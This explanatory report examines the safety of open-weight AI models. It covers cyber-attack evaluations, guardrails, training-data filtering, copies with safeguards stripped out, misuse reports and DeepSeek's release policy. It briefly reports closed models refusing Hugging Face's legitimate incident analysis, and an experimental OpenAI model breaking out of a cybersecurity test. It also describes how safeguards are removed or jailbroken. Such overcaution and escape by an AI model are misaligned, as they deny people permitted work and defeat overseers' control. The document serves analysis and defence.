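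In the second test, the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Simulated network attack | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts for the two best |

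The institutes conclude from K3's one success that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. Real networks should be harder, because the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built-in path to the end. The results are also preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the tests the institutes could run, and their overall estimate of its cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

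The institutes tested the US models in these comparisons with external safeguards switched off, to measure the most that each model could do. The public gets the same models with the safeguards on. K3 needed no such change because its safeguards didn't stop it. An attacker without special access might therefore get more practical help from K3 than from a much more capable closed model. The assessment doesn't measure how often the public versions of the US models would have refused, so it can't show how large that advantage is.

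It is also unclear which of K3's safeguards failed. The institutes first published their results four days before the weights came out, so they probably tested a hosted copy, but they don't say whether Moonshot's filter was on. If it was, it failed to block agentic hacking, which would be consistent with a filter designed mainly for political content and ordinary moderation. If it was off, the result applies only to K3's refusal training.

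### Capability, willingness and protection

News reports often merge three quantities under the word "safety":

- **Capability** is how well the model can do a dangerous task when it tries.
- **Willingness** is how often it tries when someone asks.
- **Protection** is the share of the remaining dangerous exchanges that a guardrail stops.

A simple formula shows how they combine. If *c* is the chance that the model succeeds when it tries, *w* the chance that it tries, and *g* the chance that the guardrail stops the exchange, then

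chance of dangerous help = *c* × *w* × (1 − *g*).

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | *c* | *w* | *g* | Chance of dangerous help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's service | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6% |
| Open-weight model on a host with a guardrail | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 16% |
| Same weights, self-hosted without a guardrail | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 40% |
| Same weights, fine-tuned never to refuse | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

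In this example, the closed model is the most capable but gives the least help with dangerous requests. The formula is only a rough approximation because the three numbers aren't independent. For instance, a guardrail may miss the same disguised requests that get past the model's refusal training, and fine-tuning can change a model's abilities as well as its refusals.

The assessments differ in how far they measured a model's capability and its willingness to help. CAISI's estimate that the April version of V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier concerns only capability. SaferAI's refusal count for GLM-5.2 mainly concerns willingness. For Opus 4.7, refusals interfered with measuring capability. The joint assessment of K3 measured capability and found no effective limit on willingness in cybersecurity. Of these evaluations, only Concordia AI's tested the same model with and without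 a guardrail, so only it estimates how much protection a guardrail adds.

Self-hosters get the model's full capability if they have the hardware to run it properly. They also get whatever refusal training the developer did, and can change the model to comply with requests more or less readily. They don't get the protection of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's filters. For a company that downloads V4 Pro and adds nothing, the relevant shutdown result is 40%, and the relevant jailbreak scores are the lower ones measured without added guardrails. DeepSeek's new release policy reflects this difference by requiring separate approval for the hosted service and the download, according to ChinaTechNews.

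The company can add its own guardrail, and some evidence suggests that this works. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that carry out physical tasks, using DeepSeek-V3.2, an older open-weight model, to plan their actions. Without a guardrail, about 42% of malicious instructions led to the physical harm the attacker wanted. Every guardrail tested reduced that share, but by very different amounts. RoboSafe lowered it to 15%, while AgentSpec lowered it only to 32%. RoboSafe's lead over its rivals was much wider when the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a guardrail's results with one model may not predict its results with another.

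## Filtering training data and other safeguards built into the weights

A guardrail protects a model only while someone runs the two together. Developers can also use a classifier before training, to filter the documents and practice tasks the model will learn from. Every downloaded copy of the model then lacks whatever the removed material would have taught it, even though the classifier stays with the developer.

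### How a filter works

The researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* filtered out knowledge related to biological weapons in six steps:

1. They defined the topic as the knowledge covered by a public multiple-choice test. Its questions concern subjects close to biological threats, such as virology and the history of bioweapons, but the answers are harmless to publish.
2. They gathered 198,184 labelled examples. Experts had labelled the biology documents as threat-related or ordinary, and a language model labelled the general text.
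3. They fine-tuned a small language model on these examples, so that it could score how likely any new document was to belong to the topic.
4. They chose a threshold.
5. They removed the documents that scored above it.
6. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

Running even a small classifier on hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computation, so the researchers first screened the documents with a keyword list. About 92% contained fewer than two of the listed terms and went straight into the training set. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

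Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a mistake in the filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 dangerous documents and 500,000 harmless ones about biology. The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1. The figures in this table are invented.

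| Remove documents scoring above | Dangerous documents left in | Harmless biology documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,000 | 5,000 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 45,000 (9%) |
| 0.1 | 100 | 225,000 (45%) |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes 20 harmless documents for each extra dangerous one. Lowering it again, to 0.1, removes 200 for each. At 0.1, the filter removes almost half of the model's biology training data but leaves 100 dangerous documents in it.

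*Deep Ignorance* favored removing too much data over removing too little. Its strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in the final part. A milder version used the classifier to review the flagged documents in the final part, and it cleared almost half of them.

Filtering smaller units of text can improve the tradeoff between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping useful knowledge. A textbook chapter may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a document filter has to keep or delete the whole chapter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They either left the flagged tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. Their models were too small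 to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models at filter thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering.

### Results in biology and medicine

*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The standard test of threat-related biology could be gamed by always picking the longest of the four answers, which scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the answers. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated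 subjects didn't noticeably fall.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, as a company might do innocently, didn't restore the knowledge either.

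Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a 10,000-step run on the *Deep Ignorance* model costs about $50 in chip time. At the same price per step, undoing an ordinary safeguard would cost a few dollars at most. Filtering therefore makes the computation many times more expensive, but the cost is still too low to be a real obstacle.

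Finding data to train on may be the harder part. *Deep Ignorance* used an existing collection of 24,453 documents and cites a cost of over $200,000 for making that collection and its related datasets and tests. Those documents were fairly harmless, and a set of dangerous ones could be harder to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues' estimate assumes that someone already has suitable data. The protection filtering gives therefore depends on how scarce the removed material is outside the training set, which neither study measured.

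Filtering gave almost no protection when the missing information was in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract in the prompt. The models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still read and reason and had lacked only the facts. This matters for agents that search the web, although the paper notes that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. That help would matter more to someone who can find the paper but can't understand it.

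### Larger models and other kinds of data

Evidence so far suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. This matters because a 6.9-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and larger models might learn more from the few documents that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and found that the effect of filtering grew with size. Their largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams the token-filtered model scored around chance, and its answers to ordinary health questions were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

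It also resisted retraining ten times better than a model treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge after training. In this study, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although some earlier researchers had worried that a model has to know about a danger to refuse requests about it.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend with size in models that read protein sequences instead of language. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do, and developers usually release them with open weights. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without virus proteins in the training data. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones improved at predicting the effects of mutations in both virus proteins and other proteins. The filtered ones achieved 99% of that improvement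 on other proteins but only 36% on virus proteins. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and the filter made almost no difference for some others.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost between $47 and $79 in chip time for the largest model, and much less for smaller ones. The sequences are in public databases, so scarce data offers no protection in this case. The filter still keeps the ability from people who use the model unchanged.

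Filtering has also failed for some kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can work for entire fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this is because precise facts come from a small part of the training text, most of which a filter can find, whereas a model can pick up rudeness from almost any part. Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either group because it requires some specialised facts but also a great deal of ordinary programming.

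### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on this harder case. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the weights were on Hugging Face by early November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stages that follow a model's basic training on text. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

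As Moonshot increased this training, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general text used in mid-training (a stage between basic training and reinforcement learning) and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot, which says it doesn't want its open weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability, removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

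It then compared the result with a build that had kept the security data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's own protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To solve a task, it had to achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, within three attempts. The scores come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and the last column is inferred from them.

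| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Filtering lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, doubling the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Extra training raised the score by 57 points in the unfiltered build, and filtering removed only a sixth of that gain.

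Even the 9.5-point drop is uncertain. If each task is scored as solved or unsolved, the only test sizes below 100 that fit all four percentages are 21 and its multiples. With 21 tasks, the filtered model would have solved two fewer than the unfiltered one. Two equally capable models would differ by that much in the same direction about one time in three. The rise from K3's seven tasks to 17 is much too large to be explained by chance. The test is therefore weak evidence that filtering reduced the model's hacking ability, but strong evidence that it didn't bring that ability down to K3's level.

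### Why coding skill fills the gap

To exploit a flaw, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, works out what the program does with unexpected input, writes a small program, runs it, studies the error and tries again. Programmers take almost all of the same steps to fix bugs. A model developer could remove every document that mentions exploits from the training data, and the model could still learn most of the skill from examples of ordinary debugging. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the abilities that may be too intertwined for a filter to separate.

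Moonshot's scores fit this explanation. If the filter worked, the released model trained on almost no labelled security material in the later stages, yet it still gained 48 points over K3. The test supplied the source code and a hint, much like the questions in *Deep Ignorance* that came with the abstract. A model that reasons well about code may not need to remember much about a particular kind of flaw.

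Timing may have mattered too. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which had already finished its basic training. Whatever K3 had learned about security during that training was probably still in the weights, and knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has absorbed it, according to Casper and colleagues. Filtering the basic training text might have had a larger effect, but it would have required training a model of K3's size again and could have made the model worse at programming.

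### What an unpublished test cannot show

Moonshot wrote the test, chose the tasks and ran every model. Outsiders who can't see the tasks can't judge how hard they are, whether the model's training data included the same flaws, or whether DeepSeek's model ran under equally good conditions. The 81% score also can't be compared with scores on other tests. For example, K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but achieved no full exploit in the British and American assessment. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but Maier notes that nobody outside the company can check this.

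Outsiders can now run their own tests on the released weights, but repeating the comparison would also require the unfiltered build, which Moonshot did not want to release. The scores apply only to the model as released. Someone could fine-tune it on security material, which is easy to find because defenders publish so much of it, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't indicate how quickly this would restore the lost points.

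Despite these weaknesses, comparing a model with and without filtering is more useful than a general statement that a developer filtered its data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's reasons for releasing the model anyway, one of which is that open weights let more organisations inspect old software that gets little attention. A stronger filter would hinder those organisations' work because of the same overlap between attack and defence that makes the current filter weak.

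### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues report, however, that OpenAI's researchers found one version of data filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They suggest that whether filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it, but poor documentation makes it hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

For its main test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that somebody would try to make the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained the biology version with access to a web browser and the cybersecurity version on puzzles from hacking competitions. Browser access makes this a severe test for any data filter, since the model can look up what it never learned.

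Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" level for biological risk. Unlike a refusal rate, this kind of test gives a developer an estimate of what a model can do without its safeguards. But the result was reassuring because gpt-oss itself was limited, so it can't be assumed to hold for a more capable model. A strong team outside OpenAI might also have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

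Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, ran a similar worst-case study on Inkling, its own open-weight model. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says it is interested in removing dangerous knowledge through data filtering or later training, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution".

### Training a model to resist retraining

Researchers have also looked for training methods that make a finished model harder to change. In one, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activations while ordinary text leaves them unchanged. A related method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the activations to push the model towards unwanted behaviour and trains it to behave well anyway.

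*Deep Ignorance* tested both methods. Before any tampering, circuit breaking suppressed the dangerous knowledge about as well as filtering did. After tampering, it held up much worse, and even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text soon undid it, evidently because the knowledge was still in the weights. The paper did not test a third method, TAR, because it takes a lot of computation and, in earlier tests, had damaged unrelated abilities and still resisted fine-tuning poorly.

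Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering. It stopped models from answering the biology questions even when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one alone. Nothing the team tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents supplied in the prompt.

The team also tried to teach the model falsehoods by having another language model rewrite the dangerous documents with incorrect biology, then mixing the results into the training data. This did no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models guess the answers.

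Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it burdensome. By that standard, filtering training data is the best method so far, at least for scientific knowledge, and methods applied after training have mostly added a small delay.

In a newer approach, the developer tries to confine everything the model learns about a dangerous subject to a small group of parameters during training, then deletes those parameters before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run can then produce two models, so a developer could keep the complete one for vetted users and publish the other. With data filtering, the developer would have to train a second model.

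## Misuse and defence when anyone can modify the model

A developer can filter the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests, but only before it publishes the weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that it can't recall the weights afterwards. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards while it still controlled every copy. The company had warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

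### After the download

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Ordinary software often has the same limitation, though most people who run it want security updates because the flaws put them at risk. Someone who misuses a model has no such reason to update and can keep using the old version.

The developer also has no central record of how people use the model. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer on biological risk, notes that when a model runs on a user's own computer, there is typically no way to know that the user is planning an attack with it.

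Misuse of open-weight models is hard to measure. A closed laboratory can search its logs and report the abuse it finds. But Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in a commentary on the company's threat reports, and sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid that monitoring. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent closed models.

Deleting the public copy of a model may do little once people have downloaded it. ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI to run penetration tests, is not itself a model but shows the same problem. It came out in July 2026, attackers were abusing it within weeks, and it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after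 the removal. Some belonged to researchers and authorised testers, and publicity about the program may explain part of the growth, but the removal didn't stop it from spreading.

### Altered copies

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusal training. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this takes little expertise or money. They report thousands of model versions on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds of these came from gpt-oss, although OpenAI had delayed that model's release for extra safety testing.

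The number of altered model files is a poor measure of how many people use them, and a worse measure of the harm they cause. One altered model may appear in several sizes and formats. Some people may want one for writing fiction or for security work that the original model refuses.

Altered copies matter mainly because they reduce the skill needed for misuse. Many users couldn't remove a model's safeguards themselves, but they can download a copy from someone who has already removed them. They still need hardware that can run it, and they can't use it to get knowledge that the model never learned. This is why the protection from filtering training data lasts longer than the protection from refusal training.

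### Evidence from attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally designed for security testing in which an AI model looks for weaknesses, tries to exploit them and learns from its failures. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC largely blamed the availability of these frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to models without permission. The NCSC's wording doesn't indicate how much of the rise comes from open models rather than resold access.

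Misuse through resold access to a closed model and misuse of a downloaded model call for different responses. A resold request still runs on the servers of the developer or its licensed host, so classifiers there can check it even if nobody knows who sent it. The operator can also close the reseller's account. An attacker who downloads a model decides whether to run a classifier with it, and doesn't need an account that someone could close.

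Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. AI had made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, but the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), gives less evidence about open models. It describes automated campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's required term for AI, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).) The FBI's technical description names ARTEX but no AI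 model, open or closed, and doesn't mention resold access. ThreatRoundup reports that the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in early November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. This is consistent with the NCSC's later report of more AI-assisted attacks, because those attacks used old weaknesses.

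Most of the evidence about particular open-weight models comes from capability tests, which measure what an attacker could do with them. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

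A consultant at GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions show intent, but they don't tie the model to any particular attack.

### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Even a victim with detailed records may not be able to tell which model was behind an attack. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through the system that processes datasets, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models or datasets.

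Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agent had done. They first tried closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said "refused a large part of that work".

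The staff switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own servers. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the credentials involved, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials left the company.

This is good evidence that a defender may need a model that outsiders can't restrict. It is weaker evidence that open models prevent attacks, because GLM-5.2 analysed this attack after the monitoring system had detected it. Hugging Face also has expertise and hardware that many victims lack. The company recommends having a capable model tested and ready before an incident, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". If Hugging Face had already been approved for less restricted access to a closed model, it might have avoided the refusals, but it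 would still have had to send the log outside the company.

Hugging Face first said that it didn't know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI later attributed it to a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that an experimental OpenAI model had broken out of a cybersecurity test. So closed models carried out the attack, and an open-weight model helped the victim investigate it. OpenAI could identify its models, but if the agent had used a downloaded model on its operator's own machines, no developer would have had a record of its use.

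### Independence and research

The permanence of open weights also has advantages. The UK's AISI describes open-weight models as a dependable base that a provider can't change or withdraw. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of US export controls. That same summer, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. A company running a downloaded model on its own servers could have kept working throughout.

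Open weights also help researchers, who can examine a model's internal calculations and change them to see what happens. AISI says that certain types of safety research, including some of its own, need this access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models give these academics another option, and their research can also help defenders, who need to know which attacks will work.

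### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. This is plausible because if one organisation finds a good way to use an open model to detect intruders, others can copy the method and run the same model without a laboratory's approval.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2, calls this overstated and says attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, which locks an organisation's files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital needs longer to change its defences. Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

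Much of the disagreement is about the time between finding a defence and using it. If attackers need one week to exploit a newly published flaw and a hospital needs eight weeks to install the repair, the hospital is exposed for seven weeks. A model that finds the flaw and writes the repair sooner doesn't shorten that period if the hospital still takes eight weeks to install it.

Delangue's argument is stronger where one organisation can repair software for many others. Horne said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Each organisation that runs the software must still install the patches.

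For now, the NCSC's evidence supports Papadatos's view, because the attacks it saw exploited weaknesses that organisations already knew how to fix. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* makes a similar point, that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker's agent can fail thousands of times with little consequence, while a defender's agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers could endanger patients.

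The attack frameworks currently generate a lot of suspicious activity, which makes them easy for defenders to detect, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

Most of this evidence is about AI in general. To justify releasing weights, Delangue also needs to show that defenders couldn't get the same help through vetted access to closed models, which would keep the capability from most attackers. The Hugging Face case suggests that they sometimes can't, at least at short notice.

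Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere. This argument for openness is a good reply to calls to withhold a model that adds little to what is already public, but it is less persuasive for a model that would give attackers abilities they can't yet get.

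### Closed models can fail and be repaired

Safeguards on closed models also fail. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks that worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Mishcon de Reya describes a case, documented by Anthropic, in which a state-sponsored attacker turned the company's programming tool Claude Code into an autonomous attack platform.

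The developer of a closed model has the advantage of being able to update its safeguards after release. For example, after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that blocked their technique almost every time. The change applied to every user, so anyone who relied on that technique had to find another. By contrast, an open-weight model whose safeguards have been removed keeps working for as long as someone has a copy.

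The value of this advantage depends on how quickly the developer responds. If attackers find a new bypass every 30 days and the developer closes each one in six days, the model is vulnerable 20% of the time. If repairs take 30 days, it is always vulnerable. The developer also has to learn about a bypass before fixing it, and the existence of hundreds of universal jailbreaks suggests that fixing one may leave many others. Repairs can also have side effects. Fable 5's new classifier flagged more harmless programming requests, and overcautious safeguards of this kind drove Hugging Face to an open-weight model.

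### Whom an optional classifier protects

An optional classifier mainly protects careful operators and their customers. A school can use one to keep a chatbot from giving pupils advice on self-harm. A software company can use one to stop customers from using its service for attacks, which also protects the people those customers would have attacked. But a classifier doesn't protect the victims of an attacker who runs the model without it.

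Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. If 900 of them use a service with a classifier that stops 90% of them, and the other 100 run their own copies without one, the classifier reduces the number who get dangerous help from 1,000 to 190.

| Invented example | Without the classifier | With the classifier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who get dangerous help | 1,000 | 190 | 81% |
| Total harm, if each self-hoster does 50 times as much as another misuser | 5,900 | 5,090 | 14% |

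A safety classifier is worth having even if the most dangerous people host the model themselves, but it prevents much less harm in that case. Some of the people it blocks may also move to a host that doesn't screen requests.

Potential victims therefore need protection that works whichever model an attacker uses. The FBI advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to automate urgent steps such as revoking stolen credentials, because AI-driven attacks move much faster than human ones. For biological threats, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker even after a model has helped plan the attack.

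## How developers and governments decide which weights to release

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer limit what others do with the model. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk (the risk of harm on a very large scale), which includes its rules for deciding whether to release weights.

Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from a Shanghai news site, noted on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website. The article relies on copies that readers had saved and gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting or reconsidering the text, so the rules below are the ones it published on 3 December.

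### How DeepSeek's policy works

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model on its hosted service and whether to release the weights. Approval for the hosted service doesn't extend to the weights, because the download doesn't include the filters on DeepSeek's servers. The policy nevertheless opens with a commitment to keep publishing weights. DeepSeek argues that open weights let outsiders inspect a model, let users keep their data on their own machines, and reduce dependence on any single supplier.

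The company assesses each model in four areas:

- **Cyberattacks**, especially large-scale ones.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, meaning help with any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
- **Harmful manipulation**, which means persuading or deceiving large populations or important decision-makers.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists self-replication, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals among the behaviours this covers.

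In each area, the evaluators must determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the evaluators also test the model with the service's filters switched off.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading closed models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets a level for each risk area separately and ignores overall rankings. A model with a mediocre average can still be the most dangerous in one field.

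| Level in one risk area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

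A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek treats as intolerable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk remaining after safeguards. DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha reports that the framework has five kinds of red line and defines each by where someone uses the model, who poses the threat, and which ability the model gives them.

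Cheng's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next steps. At L2, DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly and prioritize those that still work after release. It must also finish testing the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages. The analysis records how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and what the release adds by itself and together with earlier releases.

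DeepSeek's AI ethics committee then has to approve any L2 or L3 release. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says the committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, security, legal, product and operations, and may invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that release them. But the committee includes product staff, who have an interest in releasing models, and doesn't have to include anyone from outside. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

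If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to iFeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If it releases the model, the model card must state which risks the company assessed, summarise the results and explain the decision. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders could learn that it found a margin but be unable to check the size.

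The promised licence and acceptable-use terms are probably a weak safeguard. Cheng reports that they will cover all the harms in the policy. DeepSeek has mainly used the MIT licence, which forbids no particular use, so it would need to add terms or change the licence. Even then, the terms wouldn't physically stop anyone from misusing a downloaded copy.

### An invented model

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is excellent at hacking and unremarkable at everything else. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

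| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 65 | 80 | L3 |
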